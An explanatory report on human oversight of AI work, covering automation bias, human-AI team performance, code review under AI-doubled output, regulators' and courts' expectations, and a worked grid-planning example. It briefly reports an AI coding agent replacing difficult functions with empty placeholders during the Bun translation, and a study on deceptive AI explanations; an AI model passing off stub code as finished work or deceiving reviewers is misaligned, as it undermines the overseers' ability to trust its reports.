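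In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to announce and sometimes followed its advice when it contradicted both their training and instruments that were always correct.

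According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review covered aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed automation bias to how people allocate their attention. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, notes that researchers have also observed the bias in people with only a single task to attend to, perhaps because the machine's output was hard to verify.

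Researchers often measure automation bias by counting how many people start with the right answer and change it after seeing wrong advice. This measure leaves out omissions, which are problems people miss when a system doesn't flag them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task, and reported automation bias rates of 3.9% and 9.0% in the two samples. Participants always received advice, so the experiment could not measure omissions. This is a serious gap for a signatory, because an overload cleared as acceptable and a safety feature missing from a drawing are both omissions.

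### Whether a human reviewer improves the result

People working with AI usually do better than people working alone, but often worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

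The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46. If the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with the accuracy figures for two tasks that used the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
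| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision, as a signatory does.

This is a reason for the utility not to let the engineer overrule the surrogate on instinct. She is unlikely to estimate a line's loading better than the surrogate, so she should send a doubtful case to the full simulation. She is more likely to improve the demand forecast, for example if she knows that a developer has abandoned a data centre.

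The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from fixed options, and gained 0.19 when people created something such as text or images. The gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it differed significantly from the loss on decisions. So an engineer might write a better report with a language model's help and still be poor at deciding whether it is sound.

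The experiments are an imperfect guide to sign-off. They predate most current AI systems, and their results varied far more than chance would explain. They also measured average performance, whereas an engineer reviewing a mostly sound study needs to find its few errors.

### Evidence from engineers, planners and officials

Many of the studies that found automation bias tested people who had little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The few that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also used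 experts on suitable tasks.

This suggests that experiments on laypeople overstate the risk that a licensed engineer will miss errors in her own field. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type across a much larger set of experiments, so her licence alone is weak evidence that she will catch errors.

There is little direct evidence about engineers. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), a small study of gear design, one participant who knew little about gears decided to trust the AI and take its top suggestion. An experienced gear designer did the same. When the model rated every option equally, he became frustrated and did not rely on his own intuition.

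The outcome was better in *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (2026), a case study of a home heat pump. The AI's electrical design was plausible but omitted requirements of the US National Electrical Code and the manufacturer's limits. The designer questioned the AI further, found its hidden assumptions and corrected the design. One case does not show how often other designers would have noticed the omissions.

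Researchers have had little chance to study power grid operators working with AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy".

More evidence exists about the errors engineers would have to catch. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested whether language models could build simulations of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best open-weight models failed to produce a simulation that could run in 9.9% of tasks. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained physical errors that were hard to detect, so nearly two-thirds of the failures produced a result that might look normal.

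Language models can also produce unsupported figures that look like estimates. In *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), a model gave an exorbitant target unit cost for an unmanned ground vehicle without justification. When the researchers asked for the cost of owning the whole fleet, the model gave a figure that was only a fraction of that target. A reviewer could find the problem by comparing the two figures, even without knowing the correct costs.

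*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) found that language models were persistently poor at interpreting local regulations, and it recommends structured checks of any AI-supported regulatory analysis. It did not test whether planners catch the models' mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives some reason to worry that experts could miss them. In that study, language models attempted the exam for Poland's board of procurement appeals. They cited statutes that do not exist and misapplied real ones, but at first glance their judgments looked legally valid even to the examining jury.

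Some officials use algorithms well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which child-protection workers received algorithmic support when deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the algorithm mechanically.

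Evidence from courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while other researchers found frequent overrides. A high rate of agreement could mean that judges defer too much or that the tool is usually right.

People can also reject good advice. In a randomised experiment in Los Angeles, caseworkers from nonprofit organisations answered 49% of difficult questions correctly without help. Suggestions from a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate raised this to about 76%, so they must have disregarded many correct suggestions.

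Officials may also choose which advice to follow for bad reasons. Human-AI Coevolution, a site that summarises research, describes a public-sector experiment in which participants overruled an algorithm when the evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. An agency that measures only how often its staff disagree with a tool would miss this bias.

### Explanations and the effort of checking

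Having the AI explain its answer may not help a reviewer catch more errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations across their experiments, perhaps partly because explanations can either help or hurt. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

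Suppose the utility's language model writes that Plan B is more reliable because it strengthens the routes that carry power at peak times. The engineer cannot check this plausible explanation without further work. If the model instead names the simulation file behind each figure, it explains less but is more useful to her, because she can open the file and compare the numbers.

Inaccurate AI explanations have persuaded both doctors and laypeople. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a study in which AI explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) draws its title's conclusion from an experiment in which about 1,200 Americans judged news headlines and trivia. The experiment used GPT-3, an old model, and the participants were not judging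 work in their own profession.

People may leave an error uncorrected even when they are able to fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on an annotation task. They corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If the utility's software lets an engineer approve a page with one click but requires her to fill in a form to reject it, she will probably approve some pages that she should have rejected.

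### What happens when output doubles

People who can check one report may not be able to check fifty. Brian Neff, an engineer at the test-equipment company Liquid Instruments, told EEWorld that if AI speeds up design tenfold and verification does not change, the bottleneck moves to verification. He works for a vendor and was giving an opinion, but there are good data from software engineering on what happens when verification becomes the bottleneck.

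*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Output meant pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before anyone merges them. The average per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total output rose by a factor of 3.1 because it also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

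Human review became both rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer went on writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while roughly doubling the number approved without comment.

The company did not see a sudden rise in visible failures. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem, fell slightly as a share of all changes. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. After merging AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

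These figures are reassuring about code that fails quickly and obviously, but they are weak evidence of how well reviewers catch errors, because the revert rate also depends on how many bad changes developers write. Suppose 5% of 1,000 changes are bad and reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones, so ten get through. If AI reduces the share of bad changes to 2% but reviewers now catch only half, ten still get through, and the revert rate stays the same even though reviewers have become much worse at catching errors.

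A revert also requires someone to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change rather than write a fix. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. For the utility, this kind of feedback would come too late. An undersized line might first overload in a heatwave six years after construction, when nobody can undo the decision to build it.

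The merge rate is even less informative, because a reviewer who approves everything produces a high one.

The volume of work seems to reduce human review more than AI authorship does. In a study by He and colleagues, AI-written changes were no less likely to receive a human review than other changes by the same developer in the same month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar across the public code of 224 organisations. AI-written changes typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The review rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

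### One engineer and half a million lines

A person can sometimes supervise far more work than she could read, if she has a good independent test. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. As the only engineer, he translated the original 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. But Willison (2026), a software developer, independently found traces of the new code in the version of Claude Code on his computer.

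The change added about a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read roughly one line a second, day and night. Instead, he had two separate instances of Claude look for faults in each piece of code without seeing the reasoning of the instance that wrote it. He read some of the code and the reviewers' findings himself. When he saw a recurring fault, such as Claude replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, he changed the instructions and had the work redone.

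The main safeguard was a suite of about 60,000 tests that people had built for the old version. The new code had to pass it on six platforms before Sumner merged it. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

The new code still contained 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. In one, a command ran in the test version but was missing from the released version. In another, Claude had left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit. The team fixed all 19, as software developers can do after a release.

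The utility can copy much of the Bun project's approach for its surrogate, which engineers can test automatically against the full simulation, but it has no such test for its forecast of demand in 2035. The Bun project doesn't prove that one engineer can supervise any amount of AI work, because that supervision was possible only where the work could be tested automatically.

### Failures that reached the public

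In 2025, Deloitte Australia charged the country's employment department about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report on an automated system for penalising jobseekers. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid part of the fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model to help produce the report.

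Deloitte had put its name to the report and the department had accepted and published it, so both could have looked up the references, which would have taken little expertise. The department said the corrections did not affect the recommendations. That may be true, but a reader who finds invented sources has good reason to doubt the rest of the report.

Law firms have also missed errors in AI-supported work, even though lawyers have to sign what they file. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report from April 2026 in which a leading firm blamed AI "hallucinations" for errors in a court filing.

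A wrong calculation can do much more harm than a false reference. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use generative AI, spread people's annual income evenly across the year and billed them for welfare payments that it assumed they should not have received. The government issued the debts without checking what many of these people had earned in each fortnight. Policy Options links the scheme to at least three suicides, and reports that it led to police investigations, a royal commission and an agreement to pay 475 million Australian dollars in compensation. The method was simple enough for any official to understand without an explanation of the software. The scheme needed someone who would compare the debts with payslips and had the power to stop it when they did not match.

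Public accounts of similar failures in engineering are scarce. That may be because fewer errors get through, or because outsiders can look up a false citation much more easily than they can check a structural calculation.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used this method with AI-generated plans for writing tasks. Some plans had a missing or unnecessary step, chosen so that the mistake would not be obvious. If the utility planted 30 errors across several reports and its engineers found 27, their measured catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%.

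The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a plausible but wrong transformer rating. Someone also has to keep a list of them and, before the report goes out, correct any that the engineers miss. The method is a good way to measure how well engineers review, but it is less certain that it keeps them alert to errors nobody planted.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record a judgment before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* describes experimental evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But the order alone may not help much. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 medical trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Neither approach was clearly better than the AI alone.

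Before opening the results, the utility's engineer could write down her estimate of peak demand and the lines she expects to overload. A large difference between her predictions and the results would prompt an investigation. She could not do this for 20,000 separate cases.

A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers miss different errors. Suppose each finds 70 of 100 errors. If their misses are unrelated, only about 9 errors escape both. But if 20 of the errors come from a demand forecast that both accept without question, about 21 escape. The utility would do better to have a demand specialist check the forecast than to have two grid engineers read the same report.

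The second reviewer could be another AI system. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook programming errors in every run, but AI reviewers' detection rates for errors that depended on a field's conventions ranged from 0% to 100%. In one such error, a program scheduled aircraft maintenance only after the plane had reached limits on both flying hours and flights, when reaching either should have been enough. An engineer should therefore give an AI reviewer the relevant rules rather than assume it will infer them from the design.

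Limiting workload has reasonable support, although little of it comes from testing particular limits. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research showing that people rely more on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the evidence on time pressure mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who have to approve every decision end up rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

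The utility can estimate how long checking will take. If the report has 600 figures and tracing each to its source takes three minutes, checking them all takes 30 hours. An engineer with one eight-hour day can trace 160, or just over a quarter. The utility should either give her more time or decide openly which figures she will not check. For software, He et al. similarly recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human.

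*Letting the AI abstain* when it is uncertain seems to help overall, but it can lead people to miss more problems. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of hospital clinicians, reports this benefit but also an increase in false negatives, which are cases that people wrongly judge to be clear. People may take a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong. If the utility's surrogate abstains, the software should send the case to full simulation rather than leave the prediction blank.

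*Authority to refuse* has the least direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that affect automation bias, but a reviewer can be accountable without having the power to stop a project. The main argument for giving her that power is the practical one behind the bank regulators' principle of effective challenge. A reviewer who expects her manager to overrule her also has less reason to look for errors. The number of refusals is a poor test of whether she has real power, since she might approve 500 reports in a row because all of them were sound. Planting errors in some reports can distinguish her from a reviewer who did not read them.

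### Whether oversight rules protect flawed tools

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies allowing governments to use algorithms as long as a person oversees them can do harm. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, so the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews it, and that official may take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it, and that the public should be able to examine that case before the agency goes ahead.

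Some later findings support him. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes a researcher on AI in schools who complains that the effectiveness of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) says that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional using the system and neglects the people the decision affects.

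The child-protection trial is the best evidence against Green's first objection. Grimon and Mills estimated that workers and the algorithm together would be more efficient and fairer than the algorithm alone. Some officials can therefore provide useful oversight, but Green allows for this by proposing that agencies provide this kind of evidence.

Defenders of oversight can also reply that the alternative to a flawed tool is often a flawed human process. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of denials of US food-stamp benefits are incorrect. An imperfect algorithm with imperfect review might still be an improvement. That is a good reason to compare the two processes, but it doesn't show that reviewers will correct the algorithm's errors.

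Green's argument is strongest against a rule that only requires a human to be present. It is much weaker against the utility's use of its surrogate, because the engineer can measure the surrogate's errors. If the utility tells the commission that the forecast is safe to use because an engineer reviews it, the commission should ask what errors she has caught in past forecasts and what she could have compared this one with.

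## Reasons for public decisions: planners and regulators

Even a flawless review of the utility's study would not settle which plan to build. The engineer can confirm that Plan A would leave customers short by 900 MWh a year and Plan B by only 300 MWh, but she cannot calculate whether they should pay another 40 million dollars for the smaller shortfall. A planner has to recommend a plan, the commission has to accept or reject it, and both owe the public their reasons.

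### The price of a lost megawatt-hour

Plan B avoids 600 MWh of unserved energy a year, or 12,000 MWh over 20 years. Dividing its extra cost by that amount gives the value of a lost MWh at which the two plans come out equal:

40,000,000 / 12,000 ≈ 3,333 dollars.

If the plans are otherwise equal, the utility should build Plan B if a lost MWh is worth more than that, and Plan A if it is worth less.

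The optimiser needs such a value to score plans. Suppose its settings file contains 3,000 dollars per MWh. Over 20 years, Plan A leaves 18,000 MWh unserved, which adds 54 million dollars to its construction cost for a total of 354 million. Plan B leaves 6,000 MWh unserved, which adds 18 million for a total of 358 million, so Plan A ranks first. If someone changes only this setting, to 4,000 dollars, the totals become 372 million and 364 million, and Plan B ranks first.

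The number may have been in the file for years, perhaps as the software supplier's default or a value an analyst copied from an old study. Neither the supplier nor the analyst has authority to decide how much reliability the public should buy. The commission does, but it can't exercise that authority over a number it has never seen. The planner's recommendation depends on the number, so he has to find it, learn where it came from and explain it, even if he did not choose it.

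Research narrows the choice, but planners still have to make it. In a 2013 study for Britain's energy regulator, the consultancy London Economics put the value of a lost MWh to households and small businesses at about 17,000 pounds during winter peaks. People gave much higher figures when asked what payment they would accept to put up with an outage than when asked what they would pay to avoid one. A planner who uses the higher figures instead of the lower ones treats reliable power as something customers are already entitled to, rather than something they still have to buy.

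A fixed limit can hide the value even better than a settings file. The utility's solver searched for the cheapest plan with no more than 500 MWh of unserved energy a year, which ruled out Plan A however little it cost. Whoever set the limit at 500 MWh rather than 900 therefore determined which plan the solver selected.

The planner can give the commission the break-even figure and ask whether avoiding a lost MWh is worth at least 3,333 dollars. He does not need to know the exact value of a lost MWh, and the commission can answer this question much more easily than an open one about what reliability is worth.

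### Scenarios, discount rates and who loses power

The break-even figure depends on further choices. The calculation above counts an outage in year 20 as heavily as one next year, whereas many public bodies discount later benefits. It also assumes the forecast is right. Plan B might avoid only 300 MWh a year if demand grows slowly, or 1,200 MWh if several data centres open. The table gives the break-even value of a lost MWh in each case.

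| Demand | Avoided each year | No discounting | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 MWh | 6,667 dollars | 10,699 dollars |
| Central | 600 MWh | 3,333 dollars | 5,350 dollars |
| High | 1,200 MWh | 1,667 dollars | 2,675 dollars |

If the commission values a lost MWh at 5,000 dollars, Plan B is worth building in the central case without discounting, but not at a 5% discount rate. A planner who adopts the utility's usual rate without mentioning it may have already decided whether to build Plan B.

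He also has to decide how to treat the scenarios. At 5,000 dollars and with no discounting, building Plan B wastes 10 million dollars if demand turns out low, while building Plan A forgoes a net benefit of 80 million if demand turns out high. If those were the only possibilities, a planner who weighed each loss by its probability would recommend Plan A only if low demand were at least 89% likely. One who wanted to avoid the larger loss would recommend Plan B whatever the odds, so a better forecast would help only the first planner.

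Totals also don't show who loses power. All of Plan B's improvement might go to an industrial district while a rural valley keeps its outages. If the planner values each customer's supply by what that customer would pay, wealthier customers will tend to get better service. If he gives every MWh the same value, losing one at a clinic counts the same as losing one at a car wash. The optimiser can use either valuation, but it won't account for any aim that nobody specified, such as keeping a new line away from a village.

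These decisions belong to the commission, but the planner can't avoid influencing them, because he chooses which scenarios the commission sees and sets the optimiser's objective. He still answers for presenting the choices openly and for the reasons behind his own recommendation.

### A planning exam for language models

*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* tried to test whether a language model could exercise this sort of judgment, using a benchmark called UPBench. The June 2026 paper tested 25 models on 405 scenarios about planning theory, related disciplines, governance and practice. The researchers adapted the questions from Chinese and American professional examination materials and university courses. Most of the models were small ones that anyone can download and run. The researchers thought planning agencies with sensitive data were more likely to use these, but expected the leading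 commercial models to score higher.

The scenarios came in five levels, each with its own type of question:

| Level | What the model had to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Select every correct statement | 55.3% |
| Apply | Work through a planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyze | Judge whether a claim is valid | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply the right technical term | 37.9% |

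The paper interprets the uneven scores as evidence that supposedly simple planning knowledge depends heavily on local institutions. Another explanation is the question format. A model that guesses whether a claim is valid will be right about half the time, while one that has to select every correct statement from a list will rarely succeed by guessing. The researchers found the same pattern after allowing for how difficult experts considered each question, but that doesn't remove the effect of the format.

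The label "Evaluate" is also too strong for what this level tests. In one example, the model had to supply the term "multiple nuclei model" for a description of a city with several centres. The paper presents this level as the most direct test of practical wisdom, but a model could supply every such term and still be unable to weigh 40 million dollars against fewer outages.

A language model marked many of the answers, and a panel of five planning academics and practitioners assessed others. On a sample of 60 scenarios, the automatic marks agreed moderately with the panel's (rank correlation 0.67). The scores compare the models with answer keys and experts' ratings, not with planners taking the same test, so they can't show whether a planner would have done better.

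Average scores would also be a poor guide for any particular agency. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.1% on the American scenarios, the best result in that set, but only 47.2% on the Chinese ones. An agency should test a model on the agency's own rules before relying on it.

The scenarios in which values conflicted are more useful to the utility's planner. In one, an exception to zoning rules would allow more affordable housing but change an established neighbourhood. The models typically listed the considerations and concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests. The paper calls this "wickedness paralysis" and counts it as a failure, since a professional has to take a position. Such an evasive answer may still be safer than the optimiser's ranking, which makes the choice look finished by putting Plan B at the top, because it leaves the planner aware that he has yet to choose.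 He could instruct the model to pick a side, but the values would then come from his instruction or the model's training, and he would still have to defend them.

Professional guidance supports the same conclusion, although little of it covers AI in detail. The American Institute of Certified Planners has long asked its members to exercise independent professional judgment. In Britain, the Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals, issued guidance in 2024 for people who use AI to prepare evidence. It asks them to disclose which tool they used and what it created or altered. An inspector can then see where to look for invented facts, but not who chose the values in an optimiser's formula, because an applicant could disclose the optimiser without mentioning those values.

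### What regulators ask of an applicant

When the utility files its report, the commission has to judge AI that someone else used. Nuclear regulators have considered this situation more carefully than most. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out their shared thinking in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They stress that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

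The three regulators classify AI systems by how much harm a failure could cause and how autonomously the system operates. They place a tool that helps design a safety system in a group where failure could be serious but people have time to verify the output. They want a robust verification process for such tools, because an unnoticed error could still significantly affect safety. If people can't verify the output in time, either the AI has to work properly or something more dependable has to contain its failures.

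The utility's surrogate belongs in the first group while engineers use it for planning, because they have months to rerun doubtful cases. It would belong in the second if operators used it to decide within minutes whether to switch off a line.

Low-stakes uses of AI can also raise risks elsewhere. In an example from the nuclear paper, a power plant operator uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance it can skip. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts unnecessary demands on its safety systems. A regulator that looked only at the turbine would miss the added risk to the reactor.

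The regulators also recall an engineering principle that technology should be as simple as the job allows, which may mean not using AI at all. A commission could reasonably ask the utility why it needed a surrogate. The utility has a good answer if running all 20,000 cases through the full simulation would have taken two years. If engineers could have done it in a few weeks, the surrogate saved little time and added a source of error.

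In 2024 the three regulators knew of no method for calculating the probability that an AI component would fail, and they doubted that testing alone could provide much assurance about most AI systems. That doubt also applies to the utility's 97% catch rate, which is only a test result. The regulators' answer is to rely on the surrounding system, for example by using conventional software to limit what the AI can do. Rerunning cases near the limit in the full simulation follows the same idea.

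The NRC began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in June 2023. In October 2024 it reported that the existing framework was generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. An applicant who uses AI therefore has to meet largely the same requirements as one who does not. This spares the NRC from writing rules that would soon be out of date, but each applicant has to work out how a requirement written for conventional software applies to a neural network.

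Aviation regulators have been more specific. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for evidence about the training data, the learning process and performance on new data, and for explanations suited to the model's users. In medicine, the FDA's seven steps serve a similar purpose.

Existing grid rules affect how a utility can use the surrogate, even though they don't mention AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's planning standard requires a transmission planner to identify the equipment failures likely to have the most severe effects and to have the rationale for that selection available. Saying only that the surrogate flagged these cases would be a weak rationale. The utility would also need to state how often the surrogate misses an overload and explain its own choice of cases to rerun.

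### Agencies that use AI themselves

A regulator can also use AI in its own work. The NRC has listed generative AI as a possible aid in reviewing licence renewals, applications to increase a reactor's power, and environmental effects. It already uses a tool called SimplifAI to find and draft text for licensing and oversight. According to the NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, AI does not replace NRC staff's professional judgment or legal interpretation.

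Applicants can use AI to write the documents those staff review. In a demonstration for the US Department of Energy, a tool from the company Everstar generated a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reported that a team would normally take four to six weeks. An expert reviewer likened the result to a "Revision 0 document", or first draft.

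If one language model drafts an application and another summarises it for the regulator, the summary can be accurate and still omit a hazard, such as flooding, that the draft left out. The reviewer therefore has to start from a separate list of hazards, as an engineer checking AI-drafted plans has to start from the regulations.

The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, wants to ban it completely from nuclear permitting. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the institute points out that licensing requires operators to demonstrate that they will control the risks, and argues that generative AI makes mistakes in the process more likely. This is a strong argument against letting a model write a safety analysis, because a team that spends weeks writing one has to work out how its plant could fail. The argument is weaker against a search tool that finds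 an old inspection report for a reviewer, because she can read the report herself.

Other agencies have also adopted AI tools. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa to help with tasks such as reviewing clinical trial protocols. CNN reported the following month that some employees had found it inventing studies. The British government has developed a tool called Extract, which turns old planning documents and maps into digital data. A planning officer can check a digitised boundary against the original map, which is easier than establishing, as a drug reviewer may have to, that a study does not exist.

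US federal agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The increase overstates the change in practice. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to reporting more of its uses, and most of the government's listed uses were still pilots or not yet operating.

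### The duty to give reasons

Courts ask whether a public body gave reasons that the law accepts, and rarely decide whether it made the best choice. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*.

The federal road safety agency had dropped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to fit almost all cars with automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency doubted that these would increase belt use enough. The court found the decision arbitrary. If detachable belts did not work, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. An agency has to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and its choice. The court also rejected justifications that lawyers had thought of afterwards.

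A state utility commission answers to state law, but many state courts ask similar questions. Saying that the optimiser ranked Plan B first would not connect the facts with the choice, because the ranking depends on a value that the commission has not defended. The commission would have to explain why avoiding 12,000 MWh of interruptions is worth $40 million. If a consumer group had proposed paying factories to use less power at peak times, the commission would also need to address that option because, like the airbags, it is an obvious alternative, even if it was not on the optimiser's list.

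British courts put more emphasis on what readers need from the reasons. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter*, a planning case from 2004, the House of Lords held that reasons can be brief but must be intelligible and adequate, so that people can understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the main disputed issues. EU institutions have a comparable duty under the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

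A language model can easily write readable reasons, so readability is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. The model can also produce a plausible justification for either plan after the commissioners have voted. The rule against later justifications is therefore more useful than it was in 1983, but a court can apply it only if the record shows when the commission adopted its reasons.

In a 2017 ruling on environmental permits, the Dutch Council of State addressed the software itself, a program called AERIUS that authorities used to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or other project would deposit on protected nature sites. The court required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that people could challenge them. AERIUS was a conventional program, but the reasoning applies at least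 as well to one trained on data. Under that approach, the utility's critics would receive the value of a lost MWh and the list of possible upgrades before the commission voted.

Software can help check reasons as well as write them. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, examined 50 disputed decisions about food benefits in California. They used a language model to translate the eligibility rules into formal logic, and a solver to check whether the agency's explanation was consistent with the rules. The system found violations even in explanations that looked reasonable to human readers. A failed check meant that the explanation did not justify the decision under the rules, but the decision could still have been correct.

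All 50 cases came from appeals, so they do not show how often ordinary explanations fail. The language model could also mistranslate a rule. The method suits benefits because income limits and residency conditions are fairly precise. Utility commissions often have to decide whether costs are "just and reasonable", and a solver cannot check that until someone has defined the phrase for the case.

### Whether an official who adopts a draft has decided

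Officials signed drafts written by other people long before language models existed. In *Morgan v. United States*, a 1936 case about fees at livestock markets, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider it himself. When the dispute returned in 1941, the court ruled that nobody should have questioned the official about how he reached his decision. Officials therefore have a duty to consider the evidence, but outsiders have little chance of proving that they didn't.

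In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. A tax officer had entered information into a computer system, which produced a letter apparently accepting a lump sum and cancelling the interest on a tax debt. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake. Most of the judges held that it was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The dissenting judge worried about people who rely on what government computers produce. The ruling protects the idea that decisions need a human mind, but it disadvantages the person who trusted the letter.

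On this reasoning, a commissioner who signs an AI-drafted order has made the decision herself if she has considered the main issues, could have chosen otherwise, and holds the stated reasons as her own. As a safeguard, she can write down her choice and main reasons in a few sentences before anyone asks a model for a draft. For the utility, she might write that she prefers Plan B because she values a lost MWh at well over 3,333 dollars and thinks low demand is unlikely. The model can then turn this into an order, and she can check that it has not changed her reasons. An agency with thousands of routine cases would find this much harder.

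### US rules for federal agencies

The White House (2025) announced two memos on AI from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 on how federal agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI but had not dealt with the actions agencies had already taken under it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the memos clarified which guidance now applied.

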